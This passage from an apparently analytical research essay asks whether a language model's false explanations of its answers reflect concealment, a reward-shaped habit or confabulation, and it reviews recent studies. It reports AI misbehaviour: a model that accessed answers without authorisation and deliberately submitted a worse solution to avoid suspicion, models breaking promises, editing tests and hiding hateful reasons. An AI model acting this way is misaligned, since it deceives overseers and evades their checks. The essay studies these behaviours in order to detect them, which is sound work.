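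That conclusion is too strong. As Mehta acknowledges, a model may say it noticed a hint because the question suggests there was one. Many of the models also hadn't followed the hint, and so had less reason to mention it. The most important cases are the 382 in which a model followed a hint without mentioning it. The paper classes 317 of these as denied in the follow-up and only 65 as admitted, which is evidence against the conclusion. The follow-up asked both whether the model had noticed a hint and whether the hint had influenced it. Perhaps most of these models admitted noticing the hint but denied that it had influenced them, which would reconcile the figures. If so, they knew about the hint but not necessarily what caused their answers.

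A later report is also poor evidence of an earlier state. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates this with a guessing game. The experimenter tells a model to choose a secret number and reply only "DONE". If the experimenter removes all randomness up to the final question, every run reaches that question in the same state. If the model can then give different numbers in different runs, that shared state did not determine which number it gave. Similarly, a model may construct its reason for an answer only when asked for one.

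### Interventions that change the mechanism

Looking inside the model avoids leading questions, but an intervention can disturb the mechanism it is meant to reveal. In *Schrödinger’s CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, add pairs of three-digit numbers in written steps, then altered a digit in one step. If the next step depended on that digit, its result should have changed to match, but this happened only 39.3 percent of the time on average. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it gave the original about half the time.

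This could mean that the written steps often play no part in producing the answer. But the model may normally rely on a step unless the step looks wrong. When it was free to keep writing, it pointed out and corrected the planted error in 73.3 percent of 60 sampled cases.

Kang and colleagues made the same change at different depths inside the network. Changes in the middle layers were more likely to affect the result, while earlier and later ones mostly left it unchanged. They suggest that an early change gives the model time to detect the problem and switch to another route. They also held the model's attention fixed, which controls which parts of the text it draws on, and again found that the choice of intervention affected which route the model used.

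The same thing could have happened in Eftekharizadeh's tests. The expert's sentence was still in the prompt when the intervention erased one trace of it, so the model might have used another trace. The test would then show no effect even if the explanation normally depended on the erased trace.

### Changing what the evaluator would conclude

To find out whether an omission depends on the verdict, an experimenter has to keep the cause the same and change how the evaluator will respond. Mehta tried to do this by changing the instructions. Telling models that their reasoning was being monitored and logged raised mentions of the hint from 20.7 to 21.8 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). A second experiment, on a subset of the models, compared five versions of the message:

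| What the model was told | Responses that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|
| Its reasoning is monitored and logged | 33.2% |
| A safety researcher will review it | 30.5% |
| Transparent responses get higher ratings | 37.3% |
| Hidden influences will be flagged | 39.1% |
| All of these | 39.5% |

The baseline for this comparison, 33.2 percent, already includes monitoring. The percentages correspond to 220 responses per version, too few to detect effects of this size. A simple calculation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about −5 to +13 percentage points for the effect of promising higher ratings. Even the combined message may have had no effect.

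A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not make the result much easier to interpret. From the message "Transparent responses get higher ratings", the model learns what the user wants as well as what is rewarded. A model that follows instructions would therefore mention more hints even if it ignored the evaluator. If the message had no effect, that wouldn't show indifference to reward either, because the model might not believe the promise, or it might have a habit shaped by past rewards that one sentence in a prompt can't change.

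Mehta also told models to check for hints and report any they found. When there were no hints, 68.2 percent of 220 responses still counted as reporting one. This result resembles the worked example in which an evaluator favours admissions but can't check them, and so gets false ones. But the count is doubtful, because a program made it by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", and nobody checked the results by hand. A response saying "I don't see any hints" would apparently have counted as a false report.

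In a separate comparison, the same instruction lowered accuracy from 43.6 to 27.7 percent and raised the rate of following hints from 29.5 to 53.2 percent. Differences between the questions in each condition may explain part of these changes.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, varied how bad the true reason for an answer would look. They asked three open-weight reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted into the model's private reasoning an instruction to leave out an obvious choice. In one version, the reason for avoiding Einstein was that the model hated humans. In the other, it was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. The obvious choice appeared in over 99 percent of lists without these insertions and in 7 to 44 percent with them, depending on the model and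 the reason. The researchers then asked the models why it was missing.

| Model | Admitted the hateful reason | Admitted the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

These rates may be somewhat too low, because the question seems to have followed all 30,000 responses with an inserted reason, including those that had kept the obvious choice. But the rates for the two reasons differ greatly in every model. At least one response openly described an instruction in its "private" thinking section, so lack of access to the text can't explain every omission.

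We would expect this pattern from concealment, since admitting to hatred of humans would get a worse verdict, but also from a model trained never to write hateful text, whoever is reading. Hao and colleagues found that activation patterns associated with sycophancy and deception were strong while the models gave their false explanations, and they take this as a sign of something systematic. Given Eftekharizadeh's results, though, the presence of these patterns is weak evidence that they produced the explanations.

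A model's self-report may change for reasons unrelated to an evaluator. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), models rated how aversive their situation was before and after using a tool that reframed the situation without changing their functional state. Opus 4.5's average rating fell from 4.00 to 2.55, and the ratings of three other models also fell.

Raising the stakes does seem to affect honesty in other tasks. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models favoured honesty over deception about 80 percent of the time, but that honesty tended to become less likely as its disadvantages grew. But the models were recommending what to do in a dilemma, not explaining their own answers.

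Shkolnikov ran the closest test of dependence on the verdict, using guessing-game and stock-trading experiments on two families of open-weight models. He reports direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer. In other cases, behaviour that looked deceptive arose without the mechanism it suggested.

A recipient's knowledge can affect whether a model misleads them even if the model has no plan to deceive. In ordinary writing, people seldom hide something from a person who already knows it, and a model could have learned that pattern without reasoning about what the recipient knows. Shkolnikov himself warns that a misleading strategy may come from the training data or from the role the prompt assigns. Games and simulated trades also differ from asking a model to explain its answer to a multiple-choice question.

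A better test of self-explanation would keep the question, hint and answer the same and vary only whether the evaluator will discover the hint's influence. The hints in *Lie to Me* (2026) would suit such a test. The paper uses six kinds, all pointing to the same wrong option on a given question. They range from a Stanford professor's opinion to a leaked grading key, and a model would have more incentive to hide the key's influence.

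| Study | Did the explanation omit the cause? | Did the model have usable access? | Did the omission depend on the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eftekharizadeh | Yes, almost always | Not established | Not tested |
| Mehta | Yes, in reasoning before the answer | Only the models' own word | No clear effect |
| Hao and colleagues | Yes, especially for hateful reasons | Probably to the text of the reason | Suggestive, but the evaluator stayed the same |
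| Shkolnikov | Not the question | Not the question | A preference for deceptive answers could depend on what the recipient knew |
| *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* | Not the question | Yes, after special training | Not tested |

### How explanations affect people's verdicts

An arrangement can reward misleading explanations only if explanations change verdicts, which the arrow E→V represents. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations change verdicts among people who couldn't easily check the answers themselves. The participants were high school graduates, with 25 in each of five conditions. Each participant saw eight AI answers, half of them wrong, to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems, and earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

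| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People accepted 66.0 percent of answers when they saw a supporting argument, up from 57.3 percent. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations increase false trust, but their figures don't clearly show this. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and it was highest, at 47.3 percent, when people saw no explanation. With a supporting argument it was 43.9 percent. Acceptance of wrong answers did rise by 3.8 percentage points, but each condition had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

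Another result is closer to the explanation problem, because participants judged how well a text explained why the model gave its answer. DeepSeek-R1 gave the answers, but DeepSeek V3 wrote the supporting arguments without seeing R1's reasoning, so the arguments could not have been reports of how R1 reached its answers. Participants still said that 83.0 percent of the arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 percent for R1's own reasoning.

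*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) reports a much larger experiment that found a stronger effect on belief. In it, 1,192 people rated true and false news headlines before and after reading explanations by GPT-3, now a very old model, for a total of 23,840 observations. Deceptive explanations were more convincing than honest ones.

An explanation can also mislead people without arguing for anything false. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked people to predict a model's answer to a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it. Some participants predicted correctly at first, then relied too heavily on a plausible detail in the explanation that didn't determine the model's answer.

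## What a known incentive adds once a misleading explanation is found

Suppose an evaluator discovers that the model chose B because of the hint, although it claimed to have worked the answer out on the merits. An analyst had already shown that the arrangement rewards such claims. It is tempting to conclude that the model hid its real reason to get the reward. That conclusion requires five things to be true:

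1. The arrangement rewards a false explanation more than an honest one.
2. Training taught the model to give false explanations because they earned more.
3. When the model explains itself, it takes account of what the evaluator will conclude.
4. It has access to the real cause of its answer.
5. It gave this particular explanation in order to influence the verdict, and not for some other reason.

Incentive analysis addresses only the first of these claims, and as the worked example showed, a graph without numbers isn't enough to settle even that one. If each of the other four had a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the probability that all four were true would be only 0.41.

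### The case for inferring deception from incentive

*AI Deception* makes the much stronger claim that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably engage in deceptive behaviors" when outside conditions trigger them. It borrows this three-part structure from the fraud triangle, a framework for explaining workplace fraud. The incentive comes from flaws in the training data or the reward, or from goals that generalise badly. The capability is the ability to perceive the situation, plan and act. The trigger is something in deployment, such as a gap in supervision, that lowers the expected downside of deceiving. The survey argues that when all three are present, deception is the best policy under the model's learned objective, and that removing only one of them won't reliably stop it.

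The explanation problem appears to have all three features: the reward favours claims about the merits, language models are good at writing plausible accounts, and the evaluator often can't check them. Models have also written down motives for hiding something. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

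But the survey's "inevitably" depends heavily on its definitions. It defines an incentive as a tendency that the model has *internalised* during training. Saying that a model has an incentive in this sense assumes that the reward became a motive, which is what the analyst needs to find out. In an influence diagram, by contrast, an incentive is a property of the arrangement. Carey and colleagues say only that it predicts behaviour imperfectly, assuming the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals.

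The survey tries to separate strategic falsehoods from accidental errors, such as an invented reference that happens to please a user. It looks for three signs of strategy: the falsehood becomes more likely the more it benefits the system, it recurs in similar contexts and strengthens over time, and it measurably affects what the receiver believes and does. These tests are sensible for ruling out a stray mistake, but they can't distinguish concealment from a habit learned through reward, because reinforcement would also give a habit all three signs.

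### Whether reward becomes a goal

On the sceptical view, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computation produced a high-scoring output. That computation might have involved a thought about the evaluator, but it might equally have been a tendency to sound thoughtful. If sounding thoughtful always earned reward in training, selecting for one also selected for the other, and we can't tell from the scores whether the model learned to pursue reward or to sound thoughtful. Animals, similarly, mostly pursue food, safety and company, although evolution selected them for leaving descendants.

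Supervised training has the same ambiguity. Højmark and colleagues mention a pneumonia classifier that was rewarded for correct diagnoses but learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of the features of the disease. Trained models also fall short of the best available policy, so even a correct calculation of which policy earns the most reward can fail to predict what a model does.

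The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a dispute between the AI safety researcher Alex Turner and the writer gwern over whether a system trained with reward will aim at reward. Turner argued in "Reward is not the optimization target" that the case for this conclusion rests on premises too narrow to apply to future, more powerful systems. Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The post is a request for proofs, or failing that experiments, that would show when each of them is right.

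Some of the disagreement is about words. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes how an agent learns from how it chooses actions. If training ends before deployment, the agent stops learning but continues to choose actions. The training algorithm can therefore maximise reward without the trained model aiming at it. The substantive disagreement is about how often the trained model aims at reward too. Doubts that it does are harder to defend for language models than for simpler agents, because language models have been trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about pleasing a grader can occur early in reinforcement learning, which can then reinforce them.

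Højmark and colleagues tested this by changing what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented memos, articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these two preferences. The documents described only what the grader rewards and the leadership demands, never how AI models behave, so neither copy could just imitate behavior it had read about. Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool but was pushed to break that promise.

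The models were checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, without safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before the fine-tuning, the late checkpoint broke the promise close to 87 percent of the time, so the striking change is how honest it became when it thought the grader wanted honesty. A second task, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same widening gap between early and late checkpoints.

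This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care what its grader thinks. But it comes from a single training run of a model that is now old, and it concerns a promise about a tool rather than an explanation of an answer. It also doesn't settle Turner's claim, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. That difference hardly matters for attributing concealment, though. A model that hides the hint because of what the evaluator would conclude is concealing it, whatever its reason for wanting a favourable verdict.

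Another experiment suggests how much models with similar incentives can differ. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks in a way that taught both to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues gave the models documents about which style of Python code the grader preferred, a matter unrelated to the cheating. If the models had learned only a narrow trick, this preference should not have influenced them any more than before.

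In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points without the cheating training and 86 with it. In Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points without and 15 with. Part of the difference between the models may be because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and Kimi is another company's model. But before seeing these results, Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply. An analyst who knew only that both models had been rewarded for cheating could not have predicted this difference.

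### Three hypotheses about one false explanation

Concealment, reward-shaped habit and confabulation all predict that a model which followed the hint will claim it chose the answer on its merits. A model that is concealing the hint makes this claim because it earns more reward, and a model acting from habit makes it because it earned more reward in training. A confabulating model makes it because people usually choose an answer by working it out, so this is the most plausible explanation to give. Finding the false claim is therefore only weak evidence about which of the three produced it.

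*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes a similar point about motives in general. It uses a causal graph to examine which patterns of thought would lead training to select them, and describes three kinds. *Fitness-seekers* want to be selected, or something close to it, such as reward. *Schemers* want to be selected because it will give them power to use later. *Kludges* pursue a mix of proxies that worked in training, such as flattering the user. All three take the same rewarded actions in training but may behave very differently in deployment.

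Fitness-seekers and schemers could both conceal the real cause if they had access to it, while a kludge is closer to a habit shaped by reward. So even a firm finding of concealment would not show whether the AI wanted a good score or something more dangerous. The post warns that its model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which may turn out to be the main influence on what AI systems want.

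The hypotheses make different predictions about what happens when something changes.

| Observation | Concealment | Reward-shaped habit | Confabulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false explanation that earns more reward | Expected | Expected | Expected if the flattering story is also the plausible one |
| A false explanation that earns less reward | Surprising | Surprising | Possible |
| The model comes to believe that the verdict no longer matters | Fewer false explanations | Little change | Little change |
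| Developers repeat the training without the reward | Fewer false explanations | Fewer false explanations | Little change |

A false explanation that lowers the model's reward is more informative than one that raises it. If the evaluator prefers answers chosen on their merits and the model wrongly attributes its answer to the hint, neither concealment nor habit explains the mistake well.

### An illustrative calculation

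Invented numbers can show how much each kind of evidence should move an analyst. Set habit aside for now, and suppose that the false explanation is due to either concealment or confabulation. Bayes' rule says that

new odds of concealment = old odds × P(result if concealment) / P(result if confabulation).

The false explanation alone may be only weak evidence of concealment. If a concealing model's explanation would always cite the answer's merits after the model followed the hint, and a confabulating model's would do so nine times in ten, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.9. This raises a 0.4 probability of concealment to only 0.43.

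Suppose an experimenter removes the incentive, and the false explanations then become less frequent with probability 0.8 if the model was concealing the hint and 0.1 if it was confabulating. If they do become less frequent, the odds of concealment are multiplied by 8. Ignoring the small effect of the false explanation itself, an analyst who gave concealment a probability of 0.4 should now give it about 0.84, and one who started at 0.1 should give it about 0.47. If the false explanations don't become less frequent, the odds are multiplied by 0.2/0.9 instead, and the two probabilities drop to about 0.13 and 0.02.

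An analyst who knows that a model gains from hiding a hint might raise the starting probability of concealment from 0.1 to 0.4. That is a generous increase, since it multiplies the odds by 6, and it rests on a guess about how often rewarded models conceal things. Even with this increase, the incentive alone leaves concealment less likely than not.

The evidence from the intervention has a better basis, because researchers can test the intervention on models whose motives they already know. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership. Their method usually identified the right motive, but the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this mainly to weak training of that version, but it means the ratio of 8 is itself uncertain.

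A negative result is also weaker evidence if the intervention may not have worked. Højmark and colleagues found that models could often recall the invented facts when asked, but didn't always do so during a task. If only half of concealing models would respond to the experiment, finding no change would lower a probability of 0.4 to 0.27, rather than to 0.13.

Because the model may mislead out of habit, it matters how the incentive is removed. An experimenter can change the stakes in deployment, so that the existing model believes its explanation won't affect the verdict. Or a developer can go back to a checkpoint from before the reward and repeat the training without it. The developer needs to go back because if they continued training the current model and gave every explanation the same reward, nothing would push it to drop a habit it already had.

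Suppose the analyst starts with probabilities of 0.3 for concealment, 0.3 for habit and 0.4 for confabulation. The analyst counts a model as having a habit whenever training supplied the flattering slant, whether or not the model has access to the real cause. Changing the stakes reduces false explanations with probability 0.8 under concealment and 0.1 under either habit or confabulation. Retraining reduces them with probability 0.8 under concealment, 0.7 under habit and 0.1 under confabulation.

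If the analyst only retrains, and the false explanations fall, concealment rises to 0.49 and habit to 0.43. Retraining has made confabulation unlikely but has hardly separated the other two. If the analyst only changes the stakes, and the false explanations fall, concealment rises to 0.77. Doing both gives these probabilities:

| After changing the stakes | After retraining | Concealment | Habit | Confabulation |
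|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| No change | Falls | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| No change | No change | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.78 |

In the table, we assume that the two results are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. If the false explanations became less common when the stakes changed but continued after retraining, the most likely reason might be that one of the tests had gone wrong.

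It is hard to change the stakes without changing something else. Mehta's message that transparent responses would get higher ratings also revealed what the user wanted. A capable model may also recognise such a message as a test. Højmark and colleagues show GPT-5.5 recognising a test when given a prompt in which a grader's preference conflicted with a user's, and submitting the code the user would like. They therefore put the information in training documents instead.

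At first, when the documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that other parties shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. Giving two parties opposite preferences removed the ambiguity. An experiment on self-explanation could do the same by teaching one copy of a model that graders reward claims about the merits while users want candour about hints, and teaching another copy the reverse.

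### Separate diagrams for training and deployment

The explanation problem can describe either how a model was trained or the situation in which it later explains itself. Because the same five letters fit both, it is easy to apply a conclusion about one to the other without noticing.

In a diagram of training, the decision can stand for the choice of a whole policy, and U is the score used to update the model's weights. The developer designed much of the training setup and can find out what the score depends on, so the diagram helps predict which explanations training will reinforce. In a diagram of deployment, the decision is a single explanation, and often nobody scores it. U then has to stand for whatever the trained model pursues. An analyst who copies U from the training diagram is assuming that the reward became the model's goal.

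In the worked example, calculated concealment and a trained habit can lead to different behaviour. Suppose that the evaluator in training had no evidence, so the model earned most by always claiming the merits. The developer then deploys the model under an auditor who gives the same rewards but discovers the real cause half the time. A model that wants a favourable verdict, has access to the cause and knows about the audits should now be honest, because honesty would earn 0.86 on average instead of 0.80. A model with a habit would go on claiming the merits. If the model keeps lying to the auditor, that is evidence against calculated concealment, even though its training rewarded these lies.

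The opposite case is more worrying. If the evaluator in training always discovered the real cause, honesty earned the most reward, and a diagram of training shows no reward for lying. But when explaining itself to people who can't check, a model that wants their approval would do better to claim every time that it decided on the merits, while a model with a habit of honesty would stay honest.

A mistake in either diagram can mislead an analyst. If the developer thinks the reward depends only on the final answer, but the reward model also receives the explanation, the training diagram will lack the arrow E→V and the developer will overlook a source of flattering habits. If the developer draws that arrow when the software removes explanations before scoring, they will wrongly attribute to the reward a habit that has another cause.

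In deployment, the C→E arrow matters most for attribution. Drawing it when the model has no access to the real cause makes concealment look possible when the model can only be confabulating, while omitting it when the model does have access rules out concealment too early. Omitting O→E hides the possibility that the model admits to the hint only when it can see that the evaluator already knows.

Including a doubtful arrow is safer when an analyst is screening a design for danger, but not when attributing a misleading explanation. Drawing C→E because nobody has ruled it out would mean accusing the model because we don't know what it had access to. It is better to keep versions of the diagram with and without the arrow and give each a probability.

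The separation may also become less clean. *Two notions of a goal* notes that agents which never stop learning do both kinds of optimisation at once. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* predicts that motives will change during deployment as AI systems gain better memory and continual learning. For such a system, each verdict in deployment would also train it.

### What a missing path can exclude

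The absence of a path supports a firmer conclusion than its presence. If no path runs from the explanation through the verdict to the reward, a model that understood the setup could not have misled the evaluator to get that reward. And a model with no access to the real cause can't have concealed it, whatever the reward was.

Neither conclusion means that the explanation is true. It may mislead because the model learned from human writing that people justify their answers with reasons and seldom mention a hint. *AI Deception* puts such imitation of training data at the lowest level of its account of how deception arises. Faulty generalisation can also produce a misleading explanation. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, distinguish exploiting a faulty reward from extrapolating correct feedback in unintended ways. Suppose a model was rewarded for saying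 that it had worked out its answers, and this was always true in training. It might then say the same about an answer it took from a hint, even though it was never rewarded for a false explanation.

A model can also act on an incentive that doesn't exist, because its intentions depend on how it represents the situation. Højmark and colleagues say models sometimes appear to be wrong about whether a grader is present or what it rewards.

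A missing path also gives the model no reason to avoid misleading people. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish an agent that does not intend to affect something from one that tries not to influence it. Removing the incentive to influence the evaluator's beliefs produces the first kind of agent at best, so the model may still mislead the evaluator as a side effect.

The diagram also has to include every route to reward. If the developer later trains on the user's ratings, or on conversations that users chose to continue, there is a path from the verdict to a reward even in a chat where nobody scores the explanation. That path may have shaped the model through earlier conversations. A missing path therefore rules out only one motive in one arrangement. To rule out a habit shaped by reward, an analyst would also have to show that the path was missing throughout the model's training.

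### Findings that would strengthen an attribution

The following findings, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest evidence, would support the claim that a model concealed the real cause of its answer.

1. With realistic numbers in the diagram, the false explanation earns more than an honest one. The graph's merely admitting an incentive is weaker evidence.
2. The model gives false explanations repeatedly, and more often where they earn more. This makes a stray error unlikely.
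3. Its false explanations favour it even when an unflattering story would have been just as plausible. This counts against confabulation without a trained slant.
4. Repeating the training without the reward makes the false explanations less common. This traces them to the reward, though they could still be a habit.
5. A test that doesn't suggest the answer shows that the model had usable access to the real cause when it gave the explanation.
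6. The model's explanation changes when the experimenter changes only what it believes the evaluator will discover or reward, while the question, the hint and the answer stay the same.
7. The explanation keeps changing in the direction that the model's beliefs predict in situations unlike any in its training, where a learned habit would have no familiar cue to follow.
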